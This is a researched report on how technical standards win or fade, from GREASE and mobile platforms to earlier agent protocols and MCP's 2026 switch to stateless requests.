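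Encryption can't protect a protocol from faulty software at the two ends of a connection, because that software has to read the messages. David Benjamin of Google proposed a technique called GREASE to expose such faults early. It reserves a set of values that will never have a meaning, and browsers add some of them at random to lists such as the encryption methods they support. The rules require servers to ignore these values. A server that doesn't will fail immediately, while its developers are still testing it. Without GREASE, the fault might stay hidden for years, until a real new method appeared and the server was already in use.

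Martin Thomson and Tommy Pauly explain in RFC 9170 (2021) that the best protection for an extension point is regular use. Every IP packet, for example, starts with a version number so that networks could carry several versions side by side. For more than a decade only version 4 was in general use, and some equipment stopped checking the number. IPv6 therefore needed a separate label on Ethernet, the usual technology for office networks. Thomson and Pauly regard GREASE as only a partial substitute for real use, because developers can write software that ignores its reserved values but still fails on genuine new ones. Thaler adds that designers should ask whether a whole new protocol would be easier to introduce than an untested extension point.

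### Why the middle of a stack narrows

Internet protocols form a stack, in which each layer relies on the one below. The stack has many applications at the top and many kinds of cable and radio link at the bottom, but almost all traffic passes through IP in the middle. In 2011, Saamer Akhshabi and Constantine Dovrolis built a simulation to test whether competition alone could produce this hourglass shape.

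In their model, new protocols appear at random in different layers, and each relies on a random selection of protocols in the layer below. A protocol's value is the sum of the values of the protocols that rely on it. Two protocols in the same layer compete if they have enough users in common, and the less valuable one is more likely to die the larger the gap in value. The most important assumption is that a protocol near the bottom can serve almost anything in the layer above, while one near the top serves only a few specialised purposes.

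The table works out what this means for two rivals when the layer above contains 20 protocols.

| Chance that each upper protocol relies on a given rival | Typical number of users | Users shared with the other rival |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (near the bottom) | 17 to 19 | 90% |
| 50% (in the middle) | 8 to 12 | 50% |
| 10% (near the top) | 1 to 3 | 10% |

Near the bottom of the stack, rival protocols compete for nearly the same users but are almost equally valuable, so both tend to survive. Near the top, they share so few users that they hardly compete. In the middle, they compete and one may easily have 50% more users than the other, so the weaker one is likely to disappear. Protocols that appear later in the layer above then have to rely on the survivor. Over many runs, the middle usually narrowed to a few long-lived protocols.

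The simulation shows that an hourglass can arise without a plan, but the generality of each layer was chosen, not measured. The basic model also leaves out adapters and new versions of existing protocols. Both omissions make the surviving protocols look more permanent than real ones are.

### The middle of the agent stack

The closest equivalent to IP in the agent stack is the part of MCP that lets an application list and call tools. Thousands of different tools lie above it, and general protocols such as HTTP, which carries web pages, lie below. A2A's Agent Card and task format occupy a similar position between agents. MCP and A2A would hardly compete in the model because they share few functions. A2A and its former rival from IBM did nearly the same job, so they would have competed directly.

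The methods a server uses to check who is calling and what they may do also belong to the middle, because every sensitive tool depends on them. Individual tools, prompts and user interfaces are closer to the top, where many can coexist and each can change without affecting the rest. The channel that carries MCP messages is closer to the bottom. Replacing it requires new client and server software, but no change to what the tools do.

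An adapter is easier to write for some of these parts than for others. According to Thaler, software can often translate differences of syntax seamlessly, but almost never differences of meaning. An adapter can easily rename a field, for example. But if one protocol lets an agent pause a task for three days to wait for approval and the other requires an immediate answer, the adapter has to supply behaviour that the second protocol doesn't have.

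Tens of thousands of independent projects use MCP, and as with the move to IPv6, no funder can disconnect them all. But most requests may come from a few applications, as on PostHog's server, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's models made nearly all the calls. If those two companies stopped supporting an old version on the same date, most maintainers of public servers would have a strong reason to update, much as ARPA's contractors did on the ARPANET. The two companies would have less influence over servers inside companies that run their own clients.

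Many businesses now route their agents' tool calls through a gateway that checks permissions and keeps a log. A gateway that blocks every field it doesn't recognise could stop MCP from changing, as Blue Coat's filters briefly did with TLS. End-to-end encryption, as in QUIC, would prevent this but would also stop the business from checking what its agents are doing. MCP's designers could instead borrow from GREASE by having clients occasionally add a meaningless optional field to a request, or first ask for a version that doesn't exist. This would test whether servers and gateways respond as the specification requires, and expose faults before a real revision depends on the same behaviour.

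## When did the contest between mobile platforms close?

The mobile phone industry has fought over standards for radio networks, early mobile internet services and the operating systems that run apps. In operating systems, the companies that led in 2007 did not win. A newcomer could still win in 2008 but probably no longer could by the end of 2012.

### Europe required GSM and the United States did not

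A network standard sets how a phone and a radio mast exchange signals, so a phone built for one standard can't use masts built for another. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) describes how Europe replaced its incompatible analogue systems with a common digital standard. European telephone authorities began planning it in 1982, and operators from 13 countries agreed in 1987 to deploy it. The European Community then required all its digital networks to use this standard, GSM, which had more than a million European users by the end of 1993.

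The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not finish its first auction of licences for the new digital frequencies until March 1995, and it let the winners choose their technology. Four standards came into use: GSM, TDMA, iDEN and CDMA, which the American company Qualcomm championed.

A single standard seems to have sped up adoption. In *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (2001), Gruber and Verboven compared 140 countries from 1981 to 1997 and found that competition between analogue systems slowed annual growth in adoption by about 6 to 7 percent. The effect looked similar for digital systems, but only 8 of the 87 countries with digital networks had competing standards, too few for a precise estimate. In *Entry, standards and competition* (2005), Koski and Kretschmer also found that a single standard brought digital service to market sooner and spread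 it faster.

By 2008 the European Union had 119 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people and the United States had 87, according to EUbusiness's *Single European Telecoms Market 2008 progress report* (2009). Some Europeans evidently had more than one subscription, so these figures overstate the difference in the number of users. The late American auctions would also have put the country behind, regardless of which standards its operators chose.

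The evidence on prices favours the American approach. Koski and Kretschmer found that operators sharing a standard competed less aggressively on price than operators with different ones. The FCC (2008) put American revenue per minute at 7 cents in 2006, and *Call Termination Fees* reports that average European prices were about twice American prices. But *Call Termination Fees* attributes part of the gap to the fees operators charge for completing calls from other networks, which don't depend on the radio standard.

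Competition also allowed CDMA to be tested in the market. CDMA can usually fit more calls into the same frequencies than GSM, but it arrived later and would have had no market if every country had required GSM. Cabral and Kretschmer point out in *Standards battles and public policy* that both main third-generation standards, including WCDMA, which Europe chose, used CDMA technology.

Cabral and Salant (2009), in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, give a reason why separate standards may encourage research. Suppose an improvement costs 60 and earns 50 for each of two firms that share a standard. The firm that pays for it loses 10 while its rival gains 50, so neither wants to pay. If a firm with its own standard could earn 80 from the same improvement, it would pay. Cabral and Salant show that consumers can be better off with two standards under some conditions, but they do not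 measure whether those conditions held for mobile phones.

In the next contest, too, an early lead was misleading. In January 2003, CDMA2000, the American-backed third-generation standard, had almost 32 million subscribers, and WCDMA had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's choice might prove very costly. But CDMA2000 grew quickly at first partly because existing CDMA operators could upgrade to it cheaply. Verizon, a large American CDMA operator, later chose LTE, which came from the same standards organisation as WCDMA, for its fourth-generation network. It switched off its CDMA network at the end of 2022.

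Several standards could coexist in the United States because connections between the networks let a customer of one call a customer of any other. Gruber and Verboven found no country where one of several competing systems had taken the whole market. The remaining incompatibility mainly affected operators, manufacturers and travellers.

### WAP and i-mode

Ericsson, Motorola, Nokia and the software company Unwired Planet started the Wireless Application Protocol (WAP) in 1997 to bring the internet to phones with tiny screens and slow connections. Website owners had to write separate pages in a new language, WML, and a gateway passed them to the phone. Early European users usually dialled in and paid by the minute, even while they waited for a page to load.

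The Japanese operator NTT DoCoMo launched i-mode in February 1999. Its pages used a reduced form of HTML, a language web developers already knew. Users stayed connected and paid by the amount of data they received. DoCoMo collected websites' subscription fees through the phone bill and kept only 9 percent, so even a small site could charge for its content. By spring 2002, i-mode had more than 30 million subscribers. DoCoMo's rival KDDI built a successful service with WAP technology, which suggests billing and constant connections mattered more than the page format.

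DoCoMo controlled the network, the billing and the specifications for its phones in Japan, but it had no such control abroad. Several European operators licensed i-mode from 2002, with little success. O2 launched it in Britain in 2005 and announced in 2007 that it would phase the service out.

Apple's iPhone, which went on sale in June 2007, displayed ordinary web pages, so it started with much more content than WAP or i-mode had. A large touchscreen and faster networks made that content usable. From July 2008 the iPhone could also run apps from other developers. DoCoMo began selling the iPhone in 2013, stopped accepting new i-mode customers in 2019 and scheduled the service to close in March 2026.

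Emoji, a small part of the Japanese services, survived. Apple and Google supported the operators' emoji so that messages would display properly in Japan, and the Unicode standard for text characters adopted them in 2010.

### How the leaders of 2007 lost

The table shows each operating system's percentage of worldwide smartphone sales, as estimated by the research firm Gartner. Palm Infocenter's *Worldwide Smartphone Sales Grew 3.7% Last Quarter* (2009) reproduces the figures for 2007 and 2008, and Gartner (2010) gives those for 2009. A page from the University of North Dakota lists the 2010 and 2011 figures, along with Symbian's share for 2012. The rest come from Gartner (2014), Gartner (2015) and Gartner (2018). A dash means the system was not yet on sale or has no separate figure.

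| Year | Symbian | BlackBerry | Windows | iPhone (iOS) | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 63.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 2.7 | – |
| 2008 | 52.4 | 16.6 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| 2009 | 46.9 | 19.9 | 8.7 | 14.4 | 3.9 |
| 2010 | 37.6 | 16.0 | 4.2 | 15.7 | 22.7 |
| 2011 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 2.1 | 18.9 | 46.4 |
| 2012 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 19.1 | 66.4 |
| 2013 | – | 1.9 | 3.2 | 15.6 | 78.4 |
| 2014 | – | 0.6 | 2.8 | 15.4 | 80.7 |
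| 2017 | – | – | – | 14.0 | 85.9 |

Symbian, which ran mainly on Nokia phones, led by a wide margin in 2007. Phones running Google's Android first went on sale in October 2008. Android overtook Symbian in the last quarter of 2010, with 32.9 million phones to Symbian's 31 million, according to figures from the research firm Canalys in the Los Angeles Times' *Google’s Android dethrones Nokia’s Symbian as world’s top smart phone operating system* (2011).

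Symbian lost its lead while its sales were growing. Sales of Symbian phones fell from about 78 million in 2007 to 73 million in 2008, then rose to 112 million in 2010, but the whole market grew from 122 million to 297 million between 2007 and 2010. BlackBerry's sales roughly quadrupled over the same three years. As in the browser market of the 1990s, rapid growth let a newcomer take the lead without persuading most existing users to switch.

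Smartphones had also become a consumer product. *Demand Heterogeneity, Inframarginal Multihoming, and Platform Market Stability* (Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin, 2015) describes how BlackBerry had dominated an earlier, smaller market of business users. The iPhone attracted ordinary consumers who wanted music, games and other entertainment, and they soon outnumbered BlackBerry's users. BlackBerry then tried to appeal to consumers, but it had too few to attract app developers, and without enough consumer apps it could not attract more consumers.

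### Why few developers supported a third platform

Microsoft launched Windows Phone, a replacement for its older Windows Mobile, in October 2010. The new system couldn't run Windows Mobile apps, so Microsoft had to build up a new supply. The companies announced these approximate app counts:

| Date | Apple | Android | Windows Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 300,000 | 100,000 | – |
| Mid-2011 | 425,000 | 200,000 | 18,000 |
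| June 2012 | 650,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |
| Late 2013 | 1 million | 1 million | 200,000 |

Windows Phone had as many apps in June 2012 as Android had in October 2010, when Android was about to become the best-selling system. The total therefore mattered less than which apps were missing. Instagram came to Windows Phone only in November 2013, three years after its iPhone release, and Snapchat never released an official version for it.

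Bresnahan and colleagues examined 1,044 leading US apps using data from January 2013 and found that 65 percent were available on both iOS and Android. In their model, a developer releases an app on a platform if the profit per user, multiplied by the number of users the app attracts there, exceeds the fixed cost of writing and marketing it. Developers told them that adapting an app was not technically difficult, but that a launch campaign cost about $500,000 on average.

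Suppose an app costs $500,000 to write and launch on each platform and earns $1 per user. To break even, it needs 500,000 users, which is 1 percent of a platform with 50 million users but 20 percent of one with 2.5 million. The apps in the study typically reached about 2 percent of a platform's users, so a typical app would be profitable on the large platform and fall far short of breaking even on the small one. Android shipments exceeded Windows Phone shipments by roughly the same ratio, 20 to 1, according to Bresnahan and colleagues.

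The same arithmetic explains why iOS and Android could coexist. If the large platform lost a tenth of its users, the break-even point would rise only from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. The most popular apps would stay, so the remaining users would have little reason to leave. *Heterogeneous Applications and Platform Competition* (Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin, 2020) estimated that a 10 percent increase in either platform's users would raise the total value of its apps by only about 0.2 percent. A small lead therefore did very little to produce a larger one, unlike in Arthur's model, where every adoption adds the same amount to a technology's value.

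On a small platform, even popular apps are close to the break-even point, and each one that leaves makes the platform noticeably worse. Bresnahan and colleagues calculated that a market with a third platform the size of Microsoft's at its peak would be much less stable than the market with two. They had no usage data for Windows Phone, because commercial data firms did not find it worth tracking, so they assumed that its apps would have followed the same pattern.

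Microsoft spent heavily to overcome this problem. It paid small bounties for new apps and reportedly offered selected developers up to $100,000. In February 2011 it persuaded Nokia to replace Symbian with Windows Phone. In 2013 it agreed to buy Nokia's phone business for about €5.4 billion, and in 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion on the purchase. Windows had 0.3 percent of smartphone sales by the last quarter of 2016, according to Gartner (2017).

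Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the owner of a better technology can pay users to switch. Microsoft's failure with Windows Phone shows that money alone is not enough, but it is a weak test of their argument because Windows Phone was not clearly better than its rivals. Microsoft also depended on Google, a competitor, for some important apps. Google didn't make a YouTube app for Windows Phone, and in August 2013 it blocked one that Microsoft had written.

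### Dating the close

Android, which arrived 16 months after the iPhone, was the last newcomer to win a large share of the world market. Windows Phone arrived two years after Android. The combined share of iOS and Android rose from 38.4 percent of sales in 2010 to 65.3 percent in 2011 and 85.5 percent in 2012. In May 2014, *Platform Choice by Mobile App Developers* (Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin, 2014) reported that the two systems had split the American market for the past two and a half years, or since about the end of 2011.

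These dates suggest that the window for a third platform closed between late 2010 and the end of 2012, most likely during 2011. A more exact date isn't possible, because one platform's failure doesn't prove that every other entrant would have failed. Palm's webOS, for example, launched in June 2009 and failed while the market was still open.

The close was also hard to see at the time. In April 2011 Gartner forecast that Microsoft would have 19.5 percent of smartphone sales in 2015, ahead of Apple. Microsoft's share in the last quarter of 2015 was 1.1 percent. Growth did not keep the market open either. Manufacturers sold more smartphones in 2013 than from 2007 to 2010, but most new buyers joined the two platforms that already had the apps they wanted. New browser users in the 1990s had no such reason to follow the majority.

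### How Google kept influence over Android

Android's core code is open source, so anyone may copy and change it. But many apps also depend on Google Play Services, a set of functions that Google owns and does not include in that code. A competitor would have to build this infrastructure from scratch, as the Social Science Research Council's *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025) points out. The paper asks whether AI model providers could do with MCP what Google did with Android.

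Google reinforced this dependence through contracts with phone makers and network operators. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) describes three kinds:

- Distribution agreements required manufacturers to install Google Search and the Chrome browser if they wanted Google's app store, the Play Store.
- Anti-fragmentation agreements denied manufacturers the licences for Search and the Play Store unless they promised not to sell any device with a version of Android that Google had not approved.
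- Revenue share agreements gave manufacturers and network operators part of Google's advertising income if they installed no competing search service on an agreed range of devices.

The anti-fragmentation agreements made even a small experiment risky. A manufacturer that sold 20 million phones a year and tried another version of Android on 1 million of them would have risked losing the Play Store on the other 19 million. In September 2012, Acer cancelled the launch of a phone running Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba said Google had threatened to end its cooperation with Acer, while Google said Aliyun was an incompatible version of Android.

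In July 2018 the European Commission found that Google had used these agreements to protect its dominance in search, and fined it €4.34 billion. In September 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision on revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, but upheld most of the case. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal on 2 July 2026. Claims Journal's *Google Loses EU Top Court Fight Over $4.7 Billion Android Fine* (2026) describes the ruling as legally binding, and Google has no higher EU court to appeal to.

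The Court of Justice accepted that users tend to keep the apps that come with a phone, and that Google had not shown that this was due to quality or user preference alone. It also accepted that the anti-fragmentation agreements could restrict the market for other versions of Android. The judges did not have to decide whether Google's contracts caused Windows Phone to fail. The shortage of apps would have been a problem for Microsoft even without those contracts.

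After the 2018 decision, Google let manufacturers in Europe install competing apps without losing the Play Store, gave users a choice of search services and browsers, and began charging manufacturers for its apps. By then, iOS and Android had almost the whole market. The remedies gave competing apps a better chance on Android phones but did little to help a new operating system attract developers.

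A new system did succeed later in China, where Google's app store was not available and Android users relied on Chinese stores. US sanctions cut Huawei's new phones off from Google's services in 2019. Huawei's phone sales collapsed outside China, but in China it began moving its phones to its own system, HarmonyOS, in 2021. HarmonyOS could run Android apps at first, which gave Huawei time to attract developers before it released a version that could not in 2024. A new system could therefore still enter the market where Google did not control the main complements, such as app stores, and where the system could run existing apps.

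A rival to MCP would have the same difficulty as Windows Phone if toolmakers had to pay a large fixed cost to support it. That cost may be much lower for a tool server than for a phone app, because a toolmaker can often reuse the same underlying service and doesn't need a separate advertising campaign. MCP's lead could also matter less if a new kind of agent product attracted many more users, as the iPhone did.

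## What became of earlier standards for connecting agents and software?

The closest predecessors of MCP and A2A include two agent languages from the 1990s, a family of web-service standards, a plugin system that OpenAI closed after a year, and an IBM protocol that lasted five months. They offer a fairer comparison than TCP/IP, HTML and Android, which are well documented because they succeeded. A history based on those three makes standards look more durable than most are.

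### The agent languages of the 1990s

Researchers began work on KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, around 1990, with modest funding from the US Defense Department's research agency. In *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou and Finin give the example of an agent asking for the price of IBM shares. Its message opens with "ask-one", which marks it as a question, and then names the sender, the receiver and the vocabulary it uses. The other agent replies with "tell" and the price.

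The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) formed in 1996 to write a full set of agent standards. Its members included British Telecom, Deutsche Telekom, NEC, NTT and Siemens. FIPA's language kept KQML's syntax but defined each type of message in formal logic. To "inform" another agent of a fact, the sender must believe the fact, must not already think the receiver knows whether it is true, and must intend the receiver to believe it.

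Programmers struggled to turn such rules into software. According to Labrou and Finin, the logic often had no efficient implementation, so programmers followed their own intuitions about what a message meant. Each group also wrote its own code for naming agents and finding them. As a result, two systems that used the same language often could not work together.

The field did adopt the two languages. *Augmenting Agent Platforms to Facilitate Conversation Reasoning* (2015) reports that many toolkits for building agents supported one of them as a core feature. But *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) observes that most designs led to systems in which one developer wrote all the agents. Such systems have little need for a public standard. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) found that research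 interest peaked in 2003, when agent languages featured in about 44 of every 100,000 computer science publications. FIPA's original organisation dissolved in 2005, and a committee of the engineers' association IEEE took over its standards.

Petrova and colleagues blame FIPA's complexity and its poor fit with the web. FIPA's agents had to keep track of a conversation, whereas web services usually handle each request on its own. They also argue that the agents of the time could not reason well enough to produce applications worth standardising for. Ciortea, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *A Decade in Hindsight*, also point to a lack of practical uses, since developers could connect web services by hand and managed well without agents. If FIPA failed because it had few practical uses, its failure is weak evidence about lock-in, because few users adopted the standard and then had to decide whether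 to leave it.

### SOAP and REST

SOAP had far more users before it declined. In 2000, companies including Microsoft and IBM backed it as a way for programs to call each other over the web, and the W3C approved a version in 2003. Related standards described each service (WSDL) and listed services in a directory (UDDI). These and many later additions became known as WS-*.

A program using SOAP wrapped the name of a procedure and its inputs in an XML envelope and sent it to a service. Ciortea and colleagues explain that this used the web only to transport messages and left much of the web's existing machinery unused. REST, a style that Roy Fielding described in 2000, instead gives each item its own web address and uses the web's standard commands to read or change it. If 1,000 programs request the price of the same book using REST, they all send an ordinary read request to the same address,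 so a cache can store the first answer and supply it to the other 999. With SOAP, requests usually arrived as submissions to one shared address, and an ordinary cache could not distinguish a price check from an order.

REST was also easier to try, since a developer could test a read request in a browser. Amazon offered both interfaces, and the publisher Tim O'Reilly reported in 2003 that REST accounted for 85 percent of their use. IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed their public UDDI directory in 2006. SOAP remained in use inside banks, governments and other large organisations, but REST became the usual choice for new public services.

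Amazon's example suggests why corporate support could not keep SOAP dominant. A company could add a REST interface to the same service and let customers switch one at a time. The first customer to switch did not lose access to anyone, unlike the first user to leave a telephone network.

### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, with Expedia, Instacart, Shopify and Slack among the first partners. To offer a plugin, a company published a short file describing it and a list of its operations in OpenAPI, an existing format for describing web services. Microsoft said in May 2023 that it would support the same plugins in its products. More than 1,000 plugins eventually appeared.

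OpenAI blocked new conversations with plugins on 19 March 2024 and ended the remaining ones on 9 April. It directed developers to GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that could call outside services through "actions". Like plugins, actions used OpenAPI, so a toolmaker could keep much of its technical description, but it lost its place in the plugin store.

Weak demand seems to have been the main cause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told developers in May 2023 that most plugins had not found a market, and that many companies wanted ChatGPT inside their apps more than their apps inside ChatGPT. There were technical limits too. Ehtesham and colleagues note that tool systems of this generation usually had to restart an agent when a tool's definition changed. OpenAI could close the system quickly because it owned the only client that mattered, so the makers of a thousand plugins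 had no power to keep it open.

### IBM's Agent Communication Protocol

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), an early rival to A2A, used REST, so developers could call an agent with ordinary web tools. The Linux Foundation hosted ACP. In May 2025, Ehtesham and colleagues proposed that companies adopt MCP first, then ACP, then A2A.

By the end of August, IBM's team had agreed to wind down ACP and contribute its work to A2A. IBM joined Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services on A2A's steering committee and gave ACP users instructions for moving to A2A. No published test had shown that A2A was better, but it had more partners, and the same foundation already hosted both projects. After five months, few companies can have had much ACP software to rewrite. The merger therefore shows that two protocols can combine easily while both are young, but it is little evidence of how difficult a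 later merger would be.

### The chat format that rivals copied

OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, released in March 2023, has lasted much longer. A request contains a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant". OpenAI added function calling to the interface that June. Competitors including Google, Mistral and DeepSeek now accept requests in this format, as do popular programs for running open models. A developer can often switch suppliers by changing the web address, API key and model name.

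In March 2025 OpenAI introduced a replacement, the Responses interface, and recommended it for new projects. Responses handles built-in tools such as web search and arranges messages and tool calls differently. But OpenAI promised to support Chat Completions indefinitely and called it an industry standard. It made no such promise for its Assistants interface, which few competitors had copied, and scheduled it to shut down in August 2026. This suggests that being copied protected Chat Completions, although Assistants was also still a test version.

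Chat Completions has survived only in part. OpenAI often adds new features only to Responses, and in December 2025 it announced that Codex, its coding agent, would stop supporting models that offered only the older format. The basic description of a tool has changed least. Its three parts (name, explanation and input schema) appear in Chat Completions, Responses and MCP, which Petrova and colleagues describe as a vendor-neutral generalisation of function calling.

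Translation also makes it easy to leave the old format. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) ran agent programs from several companies through one relay, which let OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code use models that neither company had made. When an adapter works this well, a widely copied format can persist without locking in its users.

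### Command lines and Skills against MCP

MCP now competes with methods that need no agent protocol. An agent with access to a command line, where programmers type instructions to a computer, can run the same programs they do. For example, it can open a GitHub issue with GitHub's own command-line program instead of an MCP tool. It can also send requests directly to a service's API, the interface the service already offers to other software.

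Agent Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, are folders of written instructions. The model starts with only each skill's name and description and loads the rest when a request seems to match. *@skills* (2026), from the makers of the agent AdaL, reports that some companies ship a command-line program with a skill that explains it, and maintain no MCP server.

The main technical complaint about MCP is how much text it adds to a model's input. Providers charge for input by the token, a unit that averages a little less than an English word. In *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents*, Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a GitHub server with 80 tools needs about 55,000 tokens to describe them. A model retains nothing between requests, so the software has to send the descriptions again each time. Over 20 requests, that comes to 1.1 million tokens. If the provider discounts repeated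 text by 90 percent, the descriptions cost as much as 159,500 tokens at full price (55,000 + 19 × 5,500).

Software can avoid most of this token use without abandoning MCP. It can start with two general tools, one for looking up other tools and one for calling them, which together take about 170 tokens. If the model then looks up three tools with 700-token descriptions and keeps those descriptions in context throughout, 20 requests use 20 × (170 + 2,100) = 45,400 tokens, before any discount.

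Supporters of the command line add that models were trained on millions of shell commands but have to rely on a description to use each MCP tool. Commands also need no server, and Malik and colleagues at Microsoft put MCP's delay at 50 to 200 milliseconds per call. However, an MCP server can keep passwords away from the model, limit each user to certain tools, return results in a predictable format and log every call. Malik and colleagues recommend the command line for a programmer's own machine and MCP wherever a company needs such controls.

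The comparison favours MCP on security because it sets a properly configured server against an unrestricted command line. In the database example, the command-line agent logs in as an administrator and could delete the customer records. A read-only database account would prevent that with either method. MCP does make controls easier to apply consistently across many users.

In a controlled test, Alier Forment and colleagues had seven agent programs, using five models between them, find an issue on GitHub, make a branch, apply and commit a change, propose it for review and count the files in a folder. They checked the results in the repository instead of relying on the agents' reports. They ran the five programs that could use MCP both with GitHub's MCP server and with the command line alone.

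In 13 matched pairs of completed runs, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. Identical runs typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so the test could not show which method used fewer tokens. The result is more credible because the researchers had previously argued for small command-line agents and expected MCP to use more tokens. It also helps explain why earlier informal estimates of MCP's extra token use ranged from 3 to 35 times.

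The choice of agent program mattered more. With no MCP server attached, the two programs that lacked MCP support used about 15,000 to 16,000 tokens per task, while the other five used between 82,000 and 411,000. Those two programs are deliberately minimal in other ways, so their lack of MCP support can't explain the whole difference. They show that an agent can do this kind of work without MCP, at least for a service that has a good command-line program.

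Token use may also depend on how the software delivers tool descriptions. Four programs sent all 44 of the GitHub server's descriptions with every request, and their completed MCP runs used a median of 216,986 tokens. The fifth, Hermes, sent seven descriptions, fetched others as needed, and used 70,836. Only Hermes worked this way, with four completed runs, so another of its features could explain the gap.

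If the argument from training is right, small models should have the most trouble with MCP, but the smallest model in the test failed only on the command line. It completed ten of its twelve runs, and both failures were in programs where it succeeded with MCP.

### What the usage figures leave open

MCP's use is still growing fast, as the figures for ChatGPT's tool calls and Neon's server show. No comparable public count covers command-line calls, direct API requests or skills, so MCP's share of all agent work is unknown. If MCP calls doubled while all tool use tripled, MCP's share would fall by a third even though its use had grown. Whether an agent has an MCP server attached is also a poor measure of use. In an earlier trial by Alier Forment and colleagues, 21 runs had a working MCP server, but agents relied on the server's tools alone in only six, and in another six they did the whole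 task through the command line.

Skills and MCP also do partly different jobs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats skills as a store of know-how and protocols as rules for interaction. A skill can explain how to file an expense claim, but the agent still needs some way to reach the accounting system. Codex and the code editor Cursor list both skills and MCP servers, so their users don't have to choose. This makes a sudden collapse of MCP less likely but a gradual move away from it easier, because a company can switch one task at a time, as Amazon's customers could with REST.

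### Six outcomes

| Standard | Start | Main backers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQML | About 1990 | US defence research agency | Remained mostly within agent research |
| FIPA's agent language | 1996 | Telecoms and electronics companies | Common in agent toolkits, rare on the open web |
| SOAP and WS-* | 2000 | Microsoft, IBM | Lost most new public services to REST |
| ChatGPT plugins | March 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Closed in April 2024 |
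| ACP | March 2025 | IBM, Linux Foundation | Merged into A2A in August 2025 |
| OpenAI's chat format | March 2023 | OpenAI, then its competitors | Still widely supported, beside a newer format |

The table shows that neither strong endorsement nor an early start guarantees survival, but it can't show how often agent standards fail. The six standards were chosen for their resemblance to MCP and A2A, and several failed before they had many users to lock in. Even if they were a random sample, one clear survivor out of six would be consistent with a true survival rate anywhere from under 1 percent to 64 percent.

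## What happened when MCP changed its own foundations?

Unlike several of its predecessors, MCP already had a large installed base when its maintainers changed its core. The change therefore tests the prediction that a winning protocol will keep its design flaws. The maintainers released the revision, version 2026-07-28, on 28 July 2026. Software that supports only this version can't work with software that supports only earlier ones.

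### One tool call before and after

Suppose the weather server from the earlier example runs on a company's machines, not on the user's computer. Under the previous version, 2025-11-25, the client had to begin with a handshake. It sent an "initialize" message with its protocol version, name and capabilities (the optional features it supported). The server replied with its own details, and the client confirmed. The client could request the list of tools and call "weather_current" only after this handshake.

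The handshake was mandatory, but Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that server developers could choose whether to issue a session identifier during it. If the server issued one, the client had to repeat it in every later request.

The new version has no handshake and no session identifier. Model Context Protocol (2026) shows the same kind of call as a single request that carries the protocol version and the client's details. The request also repeats the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway can route it without reading the whole message. A client can get a server's capabilities in advance by sending a new "server/discover" request, which every server must answer.

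Some tools need an answer from the user partway through a call, for example before deleting files. The server used to hold the connection open and send the client a question. It now ends the call with a reply marked "input required", and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached. Under the old design, the database company Supabase could not easily offer such confirmations because it ran its server without sessions.

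However, under the new design a client can no longer resume a response that breaks off midway and has to send the request again, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Long jobs need a separate extension, Tasks, in which the client checks back for the result.

### Sessions on one computer and on many

Sessions suit a server that runs on the same computer as the application. The application starts the server program, and the two usually stay connected until one of them stops. The server has only one client, so it can keep the session data in memory with almost no overhead.

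Many copies of a popular remote server run on different machines, and a load balancer distributes requests among them. Suppose there are ten copies and the load balancer picks one at random for each request. If only one copy stores the session, the next request has a one in ten chance of reaching that copy, and the chance that the next three all reach it is one in a thousand.

*Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which was to bind each client to one machine. This could overload some machines while others sat idle, and clients lost their sessions when their machine failed. GitHub instead used a shared database, which it wrote to at every handshake and read from on every request, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*.

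How long a session lasted also depended on the application. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the application closed. If a shop's server stored the customer's basket in the session, a ChatGPT user would lose the basket between adding a pair of shoes and paying for them, and a desktop user might find items from several conversations in one basket.

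In Alexander's replacement, the server returns a basket number, which the model includes in later calls. Several agents can then share a basket while each uses its own browser, which was impossible when a session set the scope of both. But the numbers will appear in chat logs, and a server without a login can't tell who is using them. Alexander recommends that such servers make the numbers hard to guess and let them expire.

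Removing sessions also made lists of tools easier to reuse. Previously, a server could offer different tools in each session, so every new session had to fetch the list again. An agent that started 20 helpers, each connecting to 10 servers, would have needed 200 requests for lists. The helpers can now share 10 stored lists.

Few servers depended on sessions. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, Alexander found that 90 percent never referred to the session identifier. Another 6.3 percent contained only standard setup code for it, and the remaining 3.7 percent used it to store data, direct traffic or check logins. A language model classified the code, and the survey left out private servers. Caitie McCaffrey, a Microsoft engineer and MCP maintainer, similarly told Arcade that roughly 90 percent of uses at Microsoft did not need sessions, and that 40 to 50 percent of protocol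 messages were overhead.

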